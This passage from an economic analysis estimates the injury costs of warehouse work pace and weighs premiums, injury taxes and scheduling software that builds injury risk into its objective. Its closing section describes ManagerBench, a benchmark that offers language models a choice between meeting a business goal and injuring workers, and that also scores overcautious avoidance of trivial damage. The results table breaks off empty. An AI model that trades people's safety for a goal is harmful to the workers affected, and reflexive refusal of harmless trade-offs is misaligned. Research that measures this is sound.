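injury cost of one more item = elasticity × injuries per worker-year × cost per injury ÷ items per worker-year

A graph in one of Amazon's internal reports shows that the warehousing industry had about five recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2018. The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more than the industry average in 2023. Combining these figures gives 6.5 injuries per 100 workers, or 0.065 per worker-year. This mixes data from two different years but is good enough here. The National Safety Council estimates that each medically consulted injury cost $48,000 in 2024, counting lost wages, medical care, administration and employers' own costs. At 250 items an hour for 2,000 hours,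 a worker handles 500,000 items a year.

Injuries then cost 0.065 × $48,000 = $3,120 per worker per year, or 0.62 cents per item. If injuries rise in proportion to pace (an elasticity of 1), each extra item also adds 0.62 cents in injury costs. The per-item estimate by Amazon's Elderwand team implies an elasticity of about 0.2, so each extra item would add 0.12 cents. If employers bear 21 percent of these costs, the part they don't bear is 0.49 cents per extra item at an elasticity of 1 and 0.10 cents at 0.2.

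If an hour of a packer's time costs the employer $25, including taxes and benefits, labor costs 10 cents per item at 250 items an hour. The external injury cost of another item is then about 5 percent of its labor cost under strict proportionality and 1 percent on Elderwand's estimate. If the employer had to pay that cost on every item, it would pay about $1.24 per hour of work in the first case and 25 cents in the second.

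These figures could be far too low, and the table shows how they change.

| Assumption | Injuries per 100 workers | Cost per injury | Cost per extra item, elasticity 0.2 | Cost per extra item, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.5 | $48,000 | 0.12¢ | 0.62¢ |
| 40% of injuries go unrecorded | 10.8 | $48,000 | 0.21¢ | 1.04¢ |
| Permanent partial disability is twice as common | 6.5 | $77,000 | 0.20¢ | 1.00¢ |
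| Pain priced in the British proportion | 6.5 | $120,000 | 0.31¢ | 1.56¢ |
| The previous three together | 10.8 | $192,000 | 0.83¢ | 4.16¢ |
| Injury rate of the Spokane warehouse in 2023 | 27 | $48,000 | 0.52¢ | 2.59¢ |

The 40 percent figure for unrecorded injuries is an assumption from the cost study that Leigh and Marcin build on. At an Amazon warehouse in New York, OSHA found 11 injuries within a month and a half that should have been logged but were not. At one in Texas, only 7 percent of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 counted as recordable, and OSHA suspected omissions. Amazon calls its recordkeeping violations clerical errors. The Texas figures don't justify multiplying the cost by 14, because the 476 injuries include small cuts that needed only a bandage. Even the adjustment in the table may be somewhat too high if unrecorded injuries tend to cost less than recorded ones.

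In Leigh and Marcin's figures, permanent partial disabilities, which leave a worker able to do some work, were 6.5 percent of cases but 62 percent of benefits. They averaged $97,000 in benefits each, compared with about $4,100 for all other cases. If pace mostly damages backs and shoulders gradually, more of the injuries it causes may be permanent partial disabilities. Doubling that share raises average benefits by 60 percent, and the table assumes that the full cost rises by the same percentage. The full cost would probably rise more, because the same underlying cost study assumes that benefits replace 35 percent of lost wages in permanent partial cases and 55 percent in temporary ones.

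The National Safety Council's *Workers' Compensation Costs* gives an average claim of $47,316 for accidents in 2022 and 2023. That is close to the $48,000, but the match means little because the two figures measure different things. The claims figure is what insurers pay and leaves out most of the worker's loss, while the $48,000 is a cost to society that covers many milder injuries. For a serious injury, an insurer's $47,000 and the $51,000 in lost earnings from California suggest a financial cost of between $51,000 and $98,000, depending on how much of the claim replaced those same earnings.

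Of the three adjustments, counting pain makes the largest difference. In HSE's figures, the total cost of a nonfatal injury is 2.5 times its financial cost, and the table applies that ratio to the American estimate. Using a British ratio is crude, but leaving pain out values it at zero. With all three adjustments, almost the whole cost is external. The employer bears only about 0.2 of the 4.16 cents if workers' compensation pays nothing for pain or for unrecorded injuries.

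### Would paying the full cost slow the work?

In the starting case, a full injury charge only slightly reduces the gain from a faster pace. A manager who gets one more item out of the same shift avoids paying someone else about 10 cents to handle it. Even at an elasticity of 1, the charge offsets 0.62 cents of that saving, and the employer already pays part of the charge.

The true effect on pace may be smaller still, because the person who would otherwise handle the item can get hurt too. If a warehouse has a fixed number of parcels to ship, slowing down means hiring more people, and each of them brings the risk of injury that goes with the job. What counts is then the injury cost per parcel, and that changes with pace by

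(elasticity − 1) × injuries per worker-year × cost per injury ÷ items per worker-year

At an elasticity of 1, this is zero. At 0.2 it is negative, so an employer that paid for every injury would save money by having fewer people work faster. Recruits also get hurt more often than experienced staff, so hiring fewer of them would add to the saving.

A fairer count for society would subtract the injuries that the extra recruits would have had elsewhere. In health care and social assistance, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 3.4 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024. If the recruits came from that sector and their injuries there cost as much, slower work would reduce total injury costs at any elasticity above about 0.5, so Elderwand's 0.2 would still be too low.

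Speeding up work by 1 percent saves about 1 percent of labor cost per parcel and raises injury cost per parcel by (elasticity − 1) percent. With $50,000 a year in labor cost and $3,120 in injury cost per worker, an injury charge would make slower work cheaper only if the elasticity exceeded 17. No study finds an elasticity close to that. All three adjustments together raise injury costs to $20,800 per worker and lower the threshold to 3.4, which is high but conceivable for a job that strains tissue just beyond what it can repair between shifts. This is a severe test, because mistakes and resignations already offset some of the labor savings, and a charge would only have to offset the rest. Still, the results suggest that an injury charge would do little about pace in ordinary packing jobs and more in heavy ones.

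The money could still change a warehouse in other ways. At $20,800 per worker, and even at $3,120, an employer would have good reason to buy a lifting aid, raise the lowest shelves or rotate people off the worst station. It would also have more reason to replace workers with a machine, or to keep injuries out of the log.

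## Insurance premiums and injury taxes

A charge for injuries slows the work only if it reaches whoever sets the pace. A packer with a sore shoulder has to file a claim, the claim has to raise the company's costs, and the company has to pass that increase on to the people who set the pace. Workers' compensation does part of this through experience rating, which adjusts an employer's insurance premium based on its own past claims.

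### How claims become a premium

An insurer first groups an employer with similar businesses and charges all of them the same rate, usually per $100 of payroll. It then multiplies the result by the employer's experience modification factor, or "mod". A mod of 1.20 adds 20 percent to the premium and a mod of 0.80 takes 20 percent off. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains the version that most states use (NCCI is the National Council on Compensation Insurance). The North Carolina Rate Bureau publishes the formula, which simplifies to

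mod = (Aₚ + W × Aₑ + (1 − W) × Eₑ + H) ÷ (Eₚ + Eₑ + H)

A is the employer's actual claim costs, usually over three years, and E is the expected costs for a similar business of the same size. The subscript p marks the primary part of the costs, which in most states is the first $18,000 of each claim. The subscript e marks the excess above that, up to a state limit. W is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the employer's size. H, the "ballast", is a constant that keeps a single claim from changing the mod too much.

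The table shows what one more claim of $48,000 costs a small and a large employer. The inputs are invented, but W and H follow the usual pattern.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium before the mod | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected claim costs over three years | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| W | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| H | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Amount of the claim that counts | $19,500 | $33,000 |
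| Increase in the mod | 0.433 | 0.015 |
| Extra premium over three years | $13,000 | $45,000 |
| Extra premium as a share of the claim | 27% | 94% |

The large employer pays back nearly the whole claim, although the claim covers only part of the injury's total cost to everyone. The small employer pays back about a quarter. Firms too small for experience rating pay only the group rate, so their own claims barely affect their premiums.

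Small firms just above the threshold can face a much higher charge for a claim. Neuhauser (2012) gives a Californian example in which a single $3,700 claim added $12,000 to premiums over three years.

The formula also penalizes frequent claims more than costly ones, because the number of claims predicts future costs better than their size does. Ten claims of $5,000 would add about $68,000 to the large employer's premiums, while one claim of $50,000 would add $46,000. This weighting suits strain injuries, which tend to produce many small claims.

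Some large employers self-insure, meaning that they pay claims out of their own funds and bear the full cost of each claim without waiting for a premium to change. Shapiro (1998), in *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, cites an analysis by Victor which found that in hazardous industries these employers had a weaker incentive to prevent injuries than insured firms whose premiums fully reflected their own claims. The ten small claims suggest one possible reason, which is that an insured firm can pay more in extra premiums than its claims cost.

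### Washington's separate rate for Amazon

A dangerous employer can also raise the group rate for the other employers in its group. In Washington, where the state runs the insurance system, grocery distributors and recyclers complained that Amazon's injuries were driving up premiums for all warehouses, as the Star Tribune's *Washington state to boost workers' comp rates for Amazon* reports. According to WorkCompCentral, claims at Amazon's facilities rose from 4 per 100 full-time workers in 2014 to 15 in 2018.

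The state responded by creating a separate group for fulfillment centers, with Amazon as its only member. The proposed rate for 2021 was $2.17 per hour worked, up from $1.89, while the rate for other warehouses fell to $1.51. The state then adopted the 15 percent increase for Amazon, which Long noted in *Washington state to boost Amazon workers' compensation* could cost the company millions of dollars a year. Because Amazon is alone in the group, the group's average is Amazon's own record, and other warehouses no longer subsidize its claims.

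The effect on pace was probably slight. At 250 items an hour, the increase was 0.11 cents an item, and Carrier Management judged that higher rates in Washington were hardly a threat to Amazon. The premium is also charged per hour, so faster work lowers its cost per item. A premium of $2.17 an hour is 0.87 cents an item at 250 items an hour and 0.79 cents at 275. If faster work causes more claims, the rate will eventually rise, but until then the company pays less per item when work speeds up.

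### Smith's injury tax

In the 1970s several economists wanted to charge employers directly for injuries. Under an injury tax, an employer pays the government a set amount for each injury. Robert Smith examined the idea in "The Feasibility of an 'Injury Tax' Approach to Occupational Safety", in Law and Contemporary Problems' *Occupational Safety and Health* (1974). Nichols and Zeckhauser's *An Assessment of OSHA* (1977) proposed replacing almost all of OSHA's safety standards with an injury tax, and three senior advisers to President Carter recommended a similar change.

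If t is the tax per injury, the employer's condition for choosing a pace becomes

B′(q) = (s × C + t) × I′(q)

If the tax t equals (1 − s) × C, the employer bears the whole cost of an injury. With an injury cost C of $48,000 and an employer's share s of 21 percent, the tax would be about $38,000.

Insurers design premiums to predict future claims, so they give less weight to bad luck and average small employers together. A tax can charge every employer the same amount for the same injury and include losses that insurance never pays. Such a tax would be hard on the small employer in the table, which would owe almost four times its yearly premium for one injury.

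Fines, by contrast, punish broken rules whether or not anyone gets hurt, so an employer that follows every rule pays no fine even if its workers are injured. Enforcement was also weak when Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote. In 1976 federal inspectors visited fewer than 2 percent of workplaces, and the average fine was $37.49 per violation.

Another advantage of the tax for regulating pace is that the government would need to estimate what an injury costs, but not how many injuries a faster target causes. The company would have a reason to work out that number from its own scan data, and could then choose between a lower target, better shelves and more rotation.

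Smith estimated that a tax of $2,000 per disabling injury, then about two months' pay for a steel industry coke oven worker, would reduce injuries by 8.8 to 12.5 percent. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the estimate might be too pessimistic, because Smith assumed that employers already paid unusually large wage premiums for risk. Even so, they did not expect any reasonable tax to cut accidents dramatically.

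Few governments have tried an injury tax. Shapiro suggests this may be because employers would fight it. He and McGarity also predicted that firms would avoid it as they avoid other taxes. Another critic, in *The Fight Over Job Safety*, accused the tax's supporters of exaggerating the faults of OSHA's rules to make the tax look better. The idea survived into the 1990s, when a Cato Institute (1991) article proposed replacing OSHA's standards and fines with either fuller experience rating or an injury tax.

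### Do premiums prevent injuries?

Deaths are a useful test because employers can hide them less easily than sprains. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi 1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on workplace deaths to examine how the risk of death varied with benefit levels. It estimated that death rates would be over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation; Shapiro gives the figure as 22 percent. Every state had such a system, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The hazards that kill workers also differ from those that gradually injure a shoulder.

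They also found that higher benefits went with lower wages, so employers recover part of what they pay in premiums. This need not weaken the incentive to prevent injuries, because a wage that adjusts to the general level of benefits does not fall further when one warehouse has another claim.

Studies of nonfatal injuries are harder to interpret. Shapiro describes Boden's review of sixteen studies, most of which found that injuries rose or stayed the same when benefits increased. Higher benefits give employers a reason to prevent injuries but also give workers more reason to file claims, and the two effects can cancel out.

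Ruser tried to separate them by comparing firms of different sizes, since larger firms' premiums depend more on their own claims. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, which covers 25 American manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979, found that higher benefits raised injury frequency less in larger firms. We would expect this if experience rating works, but large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, and Shapiro notes that Chelius and Smith could not confirm the effect.

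The strongest recent evidence comes from California's insurance rating bureau. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared employers before and after their rating changed with similar employers whose rating did not change. In the first year after employers qualified for experience rating, their claims per dollar of payroll fell 17 percent more than those of unrated employers. Among employers already rated, a mod that rose from below 1.00 to above it led to a relative fall of 8 percent by the third year.

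Employers whose mod jumps have usually just had an unlucky year, so their claims would fall even if the mod had no effect. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the change from a later year that was not used to calculate the mod. From that year to the next, claims fell by 6 percent at employers whose mod had jumped and by 1 percent at the others. Some of this difference could still be a return to normal.

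These results are also weak evidence about giant warehouses. The "medium-sized" employers, which responded most to a higher mod, had yearly payrolls of $360,000 to $880,000, enough for perhaps 7 to 18 warehouse workers. The study also did not count injuries directly, so its data cannot distinguish a claim that a worker was afraid to file from an accident that never happened. Neuhauser estimated that extending experience rating to more small Californian employers would cut their injuries and costs by 8 to 16 percent, and maintained that this was a safety effect and not a change in reporting.

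Canadian research is less encouraging. Emile Tompa and his colleagues at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto studied Ontario, where a 2004 reform greatly strengthened experience rating. The institute's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) concludes that the system seemed to encourage employers to manage claims and accommodate injured workers more than to prevent injuries. A later comparison by the institute (2016) found that claims fell further in Ontario than in British Columbia, but that British Columbia's reductions lasted longer.

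Zhang and colleagues, who cite a systematic review by Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, write that earlier research tended to support a safety effect from experience rating but was "not always conclusive". Their own results make it likely that experience rating reduces claims. It is less clear how much of that reduction reflects fewer injuries. None of these studies measured whether anyone worked more slowly.

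### Cheaper ways to cut claims

For the large employer in the table, discouraging a $48,000 claim saves $45,000 in premiums, as much as preventing the injury would. Discouraging the claim may also cost much less than slowing the work. Shapiro lists several methods: pressing workers not to file, delaying the paperwork, contesting claims and bringing injured workers back too early. Employers have also lobbied states to reduce benefits.

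The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* reports that a study in British Columbia found that injured workers commonly did not file claims. Injured Workers Online, a Canadian advocacy site, describes employers dismissing injured workers on other grounds. If that ends a worker's benefits, the claim stops adding to the employer's costs. The site's assertion that there is no direct evidence of better prevention is too strong given the Californian results, but those results do not rule out claim suppression.

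Experience rating rules that limit concealment can create other problems. In most states, only 30 percent of a claim counts if it involves medical bills but no lost wages. According to NCCI, this discount gives employers less reason to pay small medical bills without telling the insurer. But it also rewards an employer for getting a sore packer back to work before wage benefits begin. In the example, a $5,000 claim would then add about $2,000 to premiums instead of $6,800. Returning early may help her recover if she is given light duties, but it may not if she has to meet the same target.

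A high mod can lose an employer contracts as well as raise its premiums. The *Experience Rating Modification Model Act* (2025), a draft law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) for American states to consider, has a section on experience ratings and bidding for contracts. If customers reject bidders with high mods, an employer has even more reason to keep claims down by any means available.

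An injury tax would have the same weakness, and a bigger tax would increase the reward for hiding injuries. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested linking the tax to workers' compensation claims, so that workers claiming benefits would expose employers who failed to report injuries. This helps only if workers know that the job caused their pain and feel safe enough to file.

### Costs that miss the pace-setter

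Slow-onset disorders are especially easy to miss. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of black lung, which plainly comes from coal mining, but if a miner has worked in several mines, no one can say which one caused it. A damaged tendon is hard to trace to one employer for the same reason, and age or hobbies may also have contributed. Shapiro adds that managers can discount harm that will appear after they retire or after the worker changes employers.

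Temporary workers' claims go on the staffing agency's record, so experience rating may encourage companies to hand their most dangerous jobs to agencies. Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating* argues that this happened in Ontario and helped the province's temporary agency industry grow.

Premiums also respond slowly. Suppose a company whose policies run from January to December raises its target in January 2027. Under NCCI's rules, claims from that year first affect the mod in January 2029 and keep affecting it through 2031. By then, the company may have changed its software many times, and the people who chose the target may have left.

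An employer may also be unable to tell from its premium which building caused an increase. NCCI combines an employer's records across participating states into one experience mod, so the company-wide average can obscure a dangerous warehouse. A manager gets credit for hitting a productivity goal, while the whole company pays the extra premium years later.

### Billing sites and measured exposure

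A company could solve part of this problem by charging each site's budget for the injuries that happen there, including those of temporary workers. It could do this without waiting for its insurer, and it could charge more than the insured cost. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected that if accidents cost companies more, safety records would count for more in promotions, which would give managers at the lowest levels an incentive to prevent accidents.

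A single site's injury count is an unreliable measure of its pace. A warehouse with 1,000 workers and an annual rate of 6.5 injuries per 100 workers would have 65 injuries a year, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 8. If injuries rise in proportion to pace, a 10 percent higher target would add 6.5 injuries, which is less than the usual random variation. A manager could easily raise the target and still receive a smaller bill. Charging managers for reported injuries would also give them a personal reason to discourage reports.

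An exposure charge can be collected before anyone gets hurt. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed taxing exposure to workplace hazards such as noise, much as governments might tax pollution. Each firm would reduce noise until a further reduction cost more than it saved in tax. Nichols and Zeckhauser would also keep a strict upper limit for the most harmful exposures.

An insurer or head office could base the charge for pace on the lifting index, the hand activity score or the weight handled per shift. It could bill the site every week and include agency staff. The site could not lower its bill by discouraging claims. Some Danish warehouses already log the weight each person handles. Barcode scans alone would be too crude, since they don't record force.

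Setting the charge is harder. Shapiro cites Dewees and Daniels's warning that an exposure charge requires a dose-response function, an estimate of how many people fall ill at each level of exposure. Amazon's ergonomists alone produced estimates for work rate that differed by a factor of five. An injury tax doesn't require anyone to agree on the relationship between work rate and injury beforehand, because it leaves the company to discover it.

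At $48,000 per injury, the warehouse with 1,000 workers would initially owe $60,000 a week. Raising the pace by 10 percent would add $6,000 a week at an elasticity of 1, or $1,200 at 0.2. The bill would arrive in time for a manager to act on it, but an increase of this size would usually be smaller than the labor savings from the faster pace.

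## Putting injury risk into the software's objective

A weekly bill for exposure leaves a manager to work out what to change. The company could instead build the cost into the program that sets targets and assigns work, so that the cost affects the pace before the shift starts. The company could put a price on injuries, set a limit on them, or cap the work rate.

### A price, a limit or a cap

Take a group of 100 packers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Let q now be their hourly target, and B(q) and I(q), as before, the yearly value of output and the expected injuries, here for the whole group. The software then solves one of these problems:

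price: maximize B(q) − P × I(q)

limit: maximize B(q), subject to I(q) ≤ L

cap: maximize B(q), subject to q ≤ K and at least R minutes of rest per shift

P is the sum the software subtracts for each expected injury, L is the highest number of injuries it may plan for, and K is the fastest target it may set.

An example with invented numbers shows how the designs relate. Suppose injuries rise in proportion to the pace q, with 10 a year at 250 items an hour, so that I(q) = 0.04q. Suppose also that the next item is worth 0.1 × (300 − q) cents. That is 5 cents at 250 items an hour and nothing at 300, where extra mistakes and resignations cancel the labor savings. Software that ignores injuries would choose a pace of 300 items an hour.

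If P is $200,000, a little above the highest cost per injury in the earlier table, each item carries 4 cents of injury cost. The software then sets the pace at 260 items an hour, where the next item is worth exactly 4 cents. The group would have 10.4 injuries a year. A limit of 10.4 injuries a year or a cap of 260 items an hour would produce the same pace.

The shadow price of a limit is the value of the output a company gives up when it tightens the limit by one unit. Here, avoiding one more injury means slowing down by 25 items an hour, or 5 million items a year across the group. The first of those items are worth 4 cents each, so at the margin the limit costs the company $200,000 per injury avoided, the same as the price P. If a company's existing limit has a shadow price far below what an injury costs everyone, the limit is too loose. For the ordinary packing job in the earlier cost estimates,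 the shadow price would be about $770,000 per injury, which is why a charge of $48,000 hardly affected the pace there.

The designs stop being equivalent as soon as conditions change.

| What changes | Price of $200,000 per injury | Limit of 10.4 injuries a year | Cap of 260 items an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 260 items an hour, 10.4 injuries | 260 items, 10.4 injuries | 260 items, 10.4 injuries |
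| Better shelves cut the risk per item by 10% | 264 items, 9.5 injuries | 289 items, 10.4 injuries | 260 items, 9.4 injuries |
| In peak season each item is worth 3 cents more | 290 items, 11.6 injuries | 260 items, 10.4 injuries | 260 items, 10.4 injuries |
| Heavier goods raise the risk per item by 25% | 250 items, 12.5 injuries | 208 items, 10.4 injuries | 260 items, 13.0 injuries |

A price on injury risk lets the pace rise when orders are most valuable, which may be efficient, but the packers suffer the extra injuries. A limit on injury risk protects them in peak season and when the goods get heavier, but better shelves don't make them safer, because the pace can rise until the risk is back at the limit. A cap on the pace is easy to check and gives workers the whole safety gain from better shelves, but it doesn't adjust for what is in the boxes.

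A cap can account for weight if it limits an exposure index instead of the item count. Keeping the NIOSH lifting index at or below 1.0 would allow about 250 lifts an hour for the 12-pound box in the earlier example, but only about 80 for a 20-pound box on the same bench. The software would need data on posture as well as weight. *Warehouse and logistics ergonomics optimization through real time evaluation* (2023) describes one way to measure posture, a wearable motion-capture system that scores lifts automatically. In a real logistics operation, the system was more accurate than manual scoring and saved time. However, workers who already carry a scanner would also have to wear sensors.

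Caps also don't require the software to estimate how pace affects injuries. The price and the limit both depend on that relationship, I(q), and software could easily get it wrong. If it treated Core AI's finding that faster workers got hurt less as causal, it would predict that raising targets prevents injuries. Somebody still has to choose the cap, but a poor choice is easier to spot than a wrong sign in a statistical model, which can go unnoticed for years.

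### Pegging the limit to today's injuries

Amazon's Project Soteria used the second design, with the existing level of injury as its ceiling, and arrived at a pick rate 21 percent higher. Any limit set this way has the same tendency. If injuries per worker are a × q^e, where e is the pace elasticity of injury, then a measure that cuts the risk a by 10 percent lets the pace rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.9)^(1/e)

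At an elasticity of 1, the pace can rise by 11 percent before injuries return to their original level. At 0.5 it can rise by 23 percent, and at 0.2, the figure implied by one of Amazon's ergonomic estimates, by 69 percent. Mistakes and resignations would normally stop the increase sooner. Still, the less a company thinks pace affects injuries, the more it will raise the pace after each safety improvement.

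Under such a limit, a packer who suggests a better shelf height will end up working faster at the same risk. Lowering the limit whenever the work gets safer would fix this. In the example, cutting the limit by 10 percent, to match the fall in risk, would keep the pace at 260 items an hour. Cutting it by 5 percent would split the gain between output and safety, with 274 items an hour and 9.9 injuries. One argument for splitting the gain is that a company has more reason to pay for the shelves if it can turn some of the improvement into output.

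### The Danish "Ergorithm"

The most developed attempt to change the software itself is a project by Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (NFA), planned to run from September 2023 to September 2026. It concerns software that tells pickers in Danish retail warehouses which goods to put on each pallet. The project description, *Når chefen er en algoritme* ("When the boss is an algorithm"), states that this software maximizes productivity without considering the working environment. The project set out to spread lifting more evenly between workers, vary it more during the day, take account of what each person lifted on previous days and give workers more say over their tasks.

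*When the manager is an algorithm* (Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes software called the Ergorithm, which uses the warehouse's data on staffing, orders, handling times, and the weight, volume and location of goods. It gives each pallet an "ErgoScore" between 0 and 1. A pallet below 0.5 might hold light goods spread over a long distance, so the worker walks more and lifts less, while one above 0.5 might hold heavy goods stored close together. The software alternates between the two kinds to keep each worker's average at 0.5.

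The team then simulated the Ergorithm under various conditions, such as busy days and staff shortages. Workers' average scores were closer to 0.5 than with the existing software, and both their scores and the kilograms they lifted per day varied less from worker to worker. Productivity did not fall. These results were preliminary, and Bláfoss and colleagues gave no figures for how large the improvements were. NFA does not appear to have published a trial in a working warehouse since then, so nobody yet knows whether the Ergorithm reduces pain or injuries.

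In focus groups, workers liked the idea but worried about still meeting their performance targets. They also disagreed with the researchers about which pallets were good, since the workers were thinking more about targets and the researchers more about strain. This makes sense if a worker's rate depends on items picked, because a pallet of light goods scattered across the building is easy on the back but may lower that rate. If the warehouse introduces the Ergorithm without adjusting targets for walking distance, workers may rush the pallets meant to let them recover.

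The Ergorithm changes who lifts the heavy goods and when, but by design the group still lifts the same total weight in the same time. Whether this helps depends partly on the type of damage. Suppose half of a worker's muscle fatigue fades every hour, an hour of heavy work adds 3 points and an hour of light work adds 1. Her fatigue peaks at 5.6 points if she works four heavy hours and then four light ones, but at 4.6 if she alternates them. The Palmgren–Miner rule, which adds up the wear on tendons and discs, gives the same total in either order. Alternating should therefore reduce muscle fatigue more than tendon wear.

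Evening out the load between workers also has limited support. Bláfoss and colleagues recommended it in their 2024 study of logged loads, and found more mental stress after workdays on which workers lifted at least 5,000 kilograms. However, back pain leveled off at higher loads. Weighting the study's pain estimates by the number of workdays in each load band gives an average of 0.47 points of extra pain. If everyone had lifted the mean load of 1,667 kilograms every day, the corresponding estimate would be higher, at 0.59.

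That difference is well within the study's margin of error, but it is no evidence that equal loads would reduce total pain. Fairness may be the better argument for equal loads. Some workers in the study lifted almost ten tonnes in a day, and they would benefit even if their colleagues' backs got slightly worse.

### Strain in picking, line balancing and breaks

The Danish project is part of wider research on assigning physical work. Gaboleiro et al. warn that assigning warehouse tasks purely for efficiency can leave some workers with a much heavier physical load than others. *Distribution of physical workload with an ergonomic order assignment* (2024) outlines a way to spread the load evenly among the workers on a shift while maintaining productivity. *Research on order batching optimization based on improved NSGA-II algorithm* notes that random variation in orders can give one picker a large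 share of the tasks and tire that person out.

Some planning programs treat strain as a second objective beside efficiency, as in *A Bi-Objective Approach for Determining Optimal Order Picking Planning Strategy*, which aims to balance the ergonomic load among pickers. Such a program typically produces a range of plans, none of which could reduce strain further without losing some efficiency, and a manager picks one. If she rejects a plan that costs $500 more per day and would prevent one injury every 200 days, she has implicitly valued preventing that injury at less than $100,000. Writing P into the software would make that judgment explicit.

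Other methods remove strain without reducing output. Glock, Grosse and colleagues (2018), in *An integrated model to improve ergonomic and economic performance in order picking*, studied rotating pallets. Turning a pallet can bring the far boxes closer to the picker. Under the NIOSH equation, shortening her reach from 20 to 15 inches raises the recommended weight limit by a third.

Injury risk also depends on when work reaches the packers. *Operational Workload Balancing in Manual Order Picking* (2020) presents a mathematical model for balancing the daily workload of pickers in each zone of a warehouse. Suppose 20 packers have to ship 45,000 parcels in nine hours, but 18,000 of those parcels reach them in the last three. Each would pack 225 an hour for six hours and then 300 an hour. If the software released some orders earlier, each could pack 250 an hour all day. With the 12-pound box,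 the lifting index at the busiest time would fall from 1.23 to 0.99. The software can only release orders that customers have already placed, so a later cutoff for next-day delivery makes it harder to even out the pace.

On an assembly line, the equivalent problem is to divide tasks among stations so that no station needs more time than the line allows. If two stations have 60 seconds each and must share four 30-second tasks, two of which need a forceful grip, a program that considers only time may well give both gripping tasks to the same person. A limit on strain at each station would separate them without slowing the line. But if all four tasks needed a forceful grip, no arrangement would help, and the company would have to slow the line, add people or change the tools.

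To plan breaks, the software has to track how tired someone is. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a version of this for a different kind of work, in which a program sends each case either to an AI system or to a human expert whose performance changes with workload. The program counts the cases the person has handled and learns to keep an expected cost within a budget. It uses Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights that training adjusts as costs move outside the budget.

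The same method could schedule lifting, but the workload count would need to change. In that system the count rises by one with each human case and otherwise stays the same, so a break would not lower it. A warehouse version would have to include recovery, for example

fatigue after this hour = (share that remains × fatigue before) + load this hour

Both the load and the share that remains would differ between muscles and tendons, and between people.

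Existing exposure rules are a poor substitute for such a model because software can exploit their thresholds. The NIOSH rules give no credit for 30 minutes of light work after two hours of lifting, so a scheduler that minimizes the index might remove that light work, even though it would still rest a tired back. The scheduler could also lower the index by replacing two-handed lifts with fast one-handed work, which the index ignores, but this would shift the strain to the wrist.

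Whatever method a company uses, its software accounts for strain on workers only if the score includes it. The trade publication trans.info reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests new versions of an algorithm, to find better ways of grouping orders for picking. FM Logistic considered the evaluation model that scored these versions a key part of the project. Such a search can try far more variants than a human planner can, so it is also more likely to find ones that gain speed by worsening something the score leaves out.

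### How an injury term goes wrong

Even a correct price or limit can have bad effects, because there are many ways to lower I(q) without making the work safer.

One way for the software to reduce expected injuries is to give the hardest tasks to the workers least likely to be hurt. Suppose a heavy shift carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury for one worker and a 3-in-1,000 risk for another. Giving every heavy shift to the first worker minimizes expected injuries. But her low estimate is based on the work she did before, and damage to her tendons may not show up for a year or more. By the time her risk score rises, the software will have been overloading her for months. Limiting each worker's exposure would prevent this overloading, which a limit on the group's total injuries encourages.

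Software that also controls hours or discipline can get rid of people who seem likely to be hurt. If 20 of a company's 100 workers have a yearly injury risk of 16 percent and the other 80 have a risk of 4 percent, the company expects 6.4 injuries a year. Replacing the 20 with people whose risk is 4 percent lowers the expected number to 4, a fall of more than a third, with no change to the job. The program could do this without medical files by offering fewer shifts to people whose scan rate has dropped, since a sore shoulder is one reason for such a drop. If the risk scores track age or disability, the practice may also be unlawful discrimination.

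If the software predicted injury risk for the task rather than the person, assuming a typical worker, it could not improve its result by replacing people or overloading the strongest. But it also could not give lighter work to someone recovering from an injury. A company could handle such cases separately, with the worker's consent and a guarantee that the lighter work won't affect her hours.

The objective also has to count injuries to everyone on the site. If I(q) covers only the company's own employees, contracting out the unloading dock removes the dock's injuries from the calculation, just as it can remove them from the company's insurance record. Counting injuries by workstation, regardless of who employs the worker, would keep them in.

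A further problem is that software learns from reported injuries, which are

reported injuries = actual injuries × share reported

Anything that lowers the share of injuries reported looks like an improvement in safety. A program trained on Amazon's data for 2020 could end up treating the closure of first aid rooms as a way to prevent injuries, when it may only have discouraged reports of minor ones. The program would repeat whatever had coincided with a lower count, even without any intent to conceal injuries.

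The injury count leaves out harm that appears after workers leave. If half the staff leave each year, only about a quarter remain after two years. A warehouse where injuries take two years to develop would miss about three-quarters of them, even if every remaining worker reported their injuries. Faster turnover would make the record look even better. The company could follow up with former workers, but an exposure charge would be simpler.

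### Language models as managers

In all of these designs, someone writes a formula. A company might instead give written instructions to a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and let it manage schedules and targets through other software. The weight it gives to injuries then depends on its training and prompt. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) explored what workers and managers expect of AI stand-ins for managers. Many participants were willing to let them handle routine approvals such as leave requests and timesheets, but one worker doubted that they would grasp the unspoken considerations in scheduling and trade-offs.

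*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests how models make this kind of choice. Each scenario gives the model a business goal and two options, one of which meets the goal but harms people. In one example, a model managing a farm can raise the crop yield by accepting minor injuries to farmworkers. The scenarios make the harmful option tempting by describing the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, which is also true of most harm from a faster pace. In a second set of scenarios, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a model that always avoids damage scores badly.

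| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Avoided harming people after being told that only the goal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
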